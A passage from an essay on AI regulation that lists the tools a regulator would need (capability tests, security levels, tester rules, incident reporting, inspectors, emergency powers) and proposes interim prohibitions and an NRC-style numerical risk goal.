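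The regulator would also need:

- standard tests for each dangerous capability, with a score that triggers safeguards
- security levels that name the kind of attacker a developer must be able to resist
- rules on who may test a model, what access they get and how they report uncertainty
- a duty to report incidents and near misses, so that estimates of risk can improve
- inspectors who can check a developer's evidence without relying on its staff
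- a procedure for raising the standard, with an emergency power to restrict a model first and explain afterwards

A public authority should set these rules, because a company that wrote its own tests could lower the floor without mentioning cost. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51 to 78 per cent of AI experts, depending on the question, wanted third parties to set the thresholds.

Before the complete set of rules is ready, a legislature could begin with three prohibitions that require little judgment about probability: no release of a covered model without independent testing, no release of one that gives novices substantial help with a mass-casualty weapon, and no training above a stated capability level without the security required for that level. The regulator could then use a numerical risk goal in the way the NRC's advisory committee recommended in 1989. If models that followed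 all the rules still carried more risk than the goal allowed, the regulator would tighten the rules for every developer.
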